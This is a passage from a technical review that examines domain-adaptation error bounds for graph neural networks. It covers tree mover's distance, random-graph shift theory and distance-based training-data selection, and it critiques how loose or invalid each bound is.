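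In the first row, the bound is twice the error because the proof allows both the network and the best joint classifier to change between domains. In the second row, no choice of $K$ makes the bound useful. A function with constant $K$ can change by at most $10K$ between the triangle and the path, so the joint error is $1 - 10K$ for any $K$ up to 0.1. Adding the Wasserstein term of $20K$ gives $1 + 10K$, which is never below 1.

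The tree mover's distance also does not remove the effect of depth and degree. Changing one node's feature by 1 in a graph with 10 neighbours per node can change the distance for a three-layer network by up to

$$1 + 3\cdot 10 + 3\cdot 10^2 + 10^3 = 1{,}331.$$

The factor that was previously in the Lipschitz constant is now in the distance.

Chuang and Jegelka state their bound for classification error, but it holds only for the average difference between continuous outputs and labels, as does the general Wasserstein bound.

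### How well the distance predicts accuracy drops

Chuang and Jegelka trained three-layer networks to predict whether chemicals cause cancer in one of four groups (male mice, female mice, male rats and female rats), then tested each network on the other three. The Wasserstein distance based on tree mover's distance had a correlation of 0.712 with the drop in accuracy, compared with 0.489 for an earlier graph distance.

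The correlation of 0.712 means that distance accounts for about half of the variation in accuracy drops. It comes from 12 transfers but only six distances, because the distance between two domains is the same in both directions. The distance also ignores labels, so it would miss conditional shift. For example, a chemical may cause cancer in male rats but not in female mice. Only the joint error can capture such a shift.

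A high correlation does not make the bound tight. If every distance were 1,000 times as large, the correlation would still be 0.712, but the Wasserstein term would be 1,000 times as large. The same is true of Chuang and Jegelka's experiment on graph size, in which they sorted proteins into eight groups by number of nodes. The correlation was 0.97 for networks trained on the largest proteins and 0.83 for those trained on the smallest. For the plot, Chuang and Jegelka rescaled the distances so that the largest matched the greatest accuracy drop. Rescaling is reasonable when testing how well the distances predict accuracy drops, but a guarantee depends on the original scale.

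The distance can be slow to compute. For graphs with an average of 284 nodes, one pair took about 32 seconds. Without parallel computing, comparing two sets of 125 such graphs would take almost six days. The same comparison would take about an hour and a half for graphs with an average of 30 nodes.

### A theory based on random graphs

*A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (Wan, Mu and Kaski, February 2026) models how the graphs arise. It assumes that each class has its own random graph model, which draws a hidden position for every node. A node's position determines its features, and the positions of two nodes determine the strength of the link between them. A domain shift changes the distribution of positions or the rule for links.

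With $k$ classes, their bound has the form

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \underbrace{\sqrt{\Delta_D}}_{\text{discrepancy}} \cdot \underbrace{\sqrt{k/\mu_r}}_{\text{geometry}} \cdot \underbrace{(K'\Xi + K'')}_{\text{amplitude}}.$$

The domain discrepancy $\Delta_D$ grows with the Wasserstein distance between the hidden positions of the same class in the two domains. The spectral geometry depends on $\mu_r$, the smallest eigenvalue kept when the error is represented as a combination of $r$ basic patterns. A small $\mu_r$ raises the penalty because the error may vary along a pattern that the kernel treats as very complex. The amplitude limits how far the network's output can be from the correct label. It includes terms for graph size, training and the difference between the network and the true rule.

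The bound has no separate joint error term because Wan and colleagues assume that both domains share one labelling rule and that the class of functions they consider contains it. The amplitude still depends on that unknown rule. They say the bound gives qualitative predictions but is not a numerically tight estimate of error without further conditions.

In an appendix, Wan and colleagues evaluate the bound for assumed constants. With three classes and $\mu_r = 0.1$, the geometry factor is 5.5. If the hidden positions are 2 apart and an unspecified constant in $\Delta_D$ is 1, the discrepancy factor is 6. The penalty is then less than 1 only if the amplitude is below 0.03. They also set $\rho = 0.9$ to obtain a bound that holds with 90% probability. But their theorem holds with probability at least $1 - 3\rho$, so $\rho = 0.9$ gives no guarantee. A 90% guarantee requires a $\rho$ of about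 0.033.

They tested the three factors separately. On the same cancer data, the estimated distance between hidden positions had a correlation of 0.726 with test loss. Calculating the distance requires target labels because it compares positions class by class. The correlation is also based on only six distinct distances for 12 transfers.

To test the geometry factor, Wan and colleagues measured how many patterns account for 99% of the variation in a network's features. For a five-layer network on film-collaboration graphs, the average was 3.8 out of a possible 256. This supports their assumption that a few patterns are enough, but does not show that $\mu_r$ is large enough for a tight bound.

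For the amplitude, target loss fell as the simulated graphs became larger. The bound does not always predict this decrease, because with four hidden dimensions the main part of its graph-size term is proportional to $\log N / N^{1/5}$, where $N$ is the number of nodes, and this rises until $N$ is about 148.

The amplitude also contains a product over layers, so Wan and colleagues tried penalising some layers' weights more than others. Compared with a uniform penalty, a heavier penalty on early layers reduced the product of the weight norms in 88% of 60 paired runs, but average accuracy fell by 0.12 percentage points. The runs with the largest reductions tended to have the worst changes in accuracy. In a separate comparison, the heavier penalty raised accuracy by 0.26 points. A smaller product did not reliably indicate better transfer.

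### Using a distance to choose training data

A developer can also reduce the distance by choosing different source graphs, without changing the network. Li, Qiu and Tong (2025) do this in *Model-Free Graph Data Selection under Distribution Shift* with a graph dataset distance. They compare two graphs by matching their nodes so that features and links agree as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining mismatch. The dataset distance is the average mismatch when the training graphs are matched to the target's validation graphs. The mismatch between two graphs can also include the difference between their classes, multiplied by a chosen number $c$.

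Their theorem bounds the validation loss by the weighted training loss plus a constant times this distance. Their selection method, GRADATE, starts with equal weights on all training graphs. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the distance and keeps the graphs with the largest weights.

The theorem's bound has no joint error term, so its assumptions must exclude harmful differences in labels. Suppose both datasets contain the same graphs, but every label is reversed in the target. Li and colleagues measure the difference between two classes by comparing their graphs, so a source class and the target class with the opposite label count as identical. The dataset distance is therefore 0 for any $c$, although a classifier with no source errors gets every target label wrong. The theorem holds only if the loss changes smoothly with the distance, which is false here. The theorem also requires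 $c$ to be positive, but Li and colleagues set $c$ to 0 when they compare their method with unsupervised adaptation methods.

The selection was tested on six collections of graphs, with sparser graphs as the source and denser ones as the target. On film-collaboration graphs with two classes, a network called GIN reached 83.2% accuracy after training on the selected 20% of graphs, compared with 71.0% for a random 20% and 78.3% for all of them. Selection did not help on molecules tested against HIV, where a graph convolutional network scored 0.599 with the selected 20%, 0.615 with a random 20% and 0.625 with all the data. The main text does not give the theorem's constant or compare the complete bound with these errors.

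### What researchers have computed

Several other papers use bounds only to justify a method's design. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides a large shift into smaller ones by generating intermediate graphs. Its bound has unspecified constants and a term for dependence between nodes, which the method does not optimise. The method outperformed the best alternative by an average of 5.02% on 15 datasets.

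In *Efficient Memory Crystallization for Graph Learning under Non-Stationary Distribution Shifts*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapt a network to a series of changing graphs. They describe their bound as tighter because it has no divergence term. The bound adds the network's disagreement with the source rule to the disagreement between the source and target rules, both measured on the target. Calculating the second disagreement requires target labels. If a network makes no target errors but the source rule is wrong on the entire target, the bound is 2.

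*Can Modifying Data Address Graph Domain Adaptation?* (2024) bounds the difference between two graphs' representations, not the target error. The bound contains two unspecified constants, one of which remains even when the graphs are identical. Yang, Chen and colleagues call their spectral bound tight in *Disentangled Graph Spectral Domain Adaptation*, but a bound that is tight in theory may still be far from the measured error.

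The table records how the main works used their bounds.

| Work | What the researchers computed | Use of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Feature distance and spectral penalties during training | Motivation for a method |
| Liu and colleagues | Feature distance during training | Motivation for a method |
| Chuang and Jegelka | Distance between domains | One term compared with accuracy drops |
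| Wan and colleagues | Stand-ins for separate terms on data, and the whole formula for assumed constants | Qualitative predictions |
| Li and colleagues | Distance between datasets | One term minimised to select data |
| Lei and colleagues | Distances used to build intermediate domains | Motivation for a method |
| Hou and colleagues | No value for the whole bound | Motivation for a method |

Chuang and Jegelka's cancer experiment provides enough data to compare each bound directly with the measured target error. They already had the distances and the errors on all four groups. They could have calculated an upper limit on each network's Lipschitz constant from its weights and estimated the joint error from the labels. Adding the terms would show how far each bound lies above the target error, if both use the same continuous loss.
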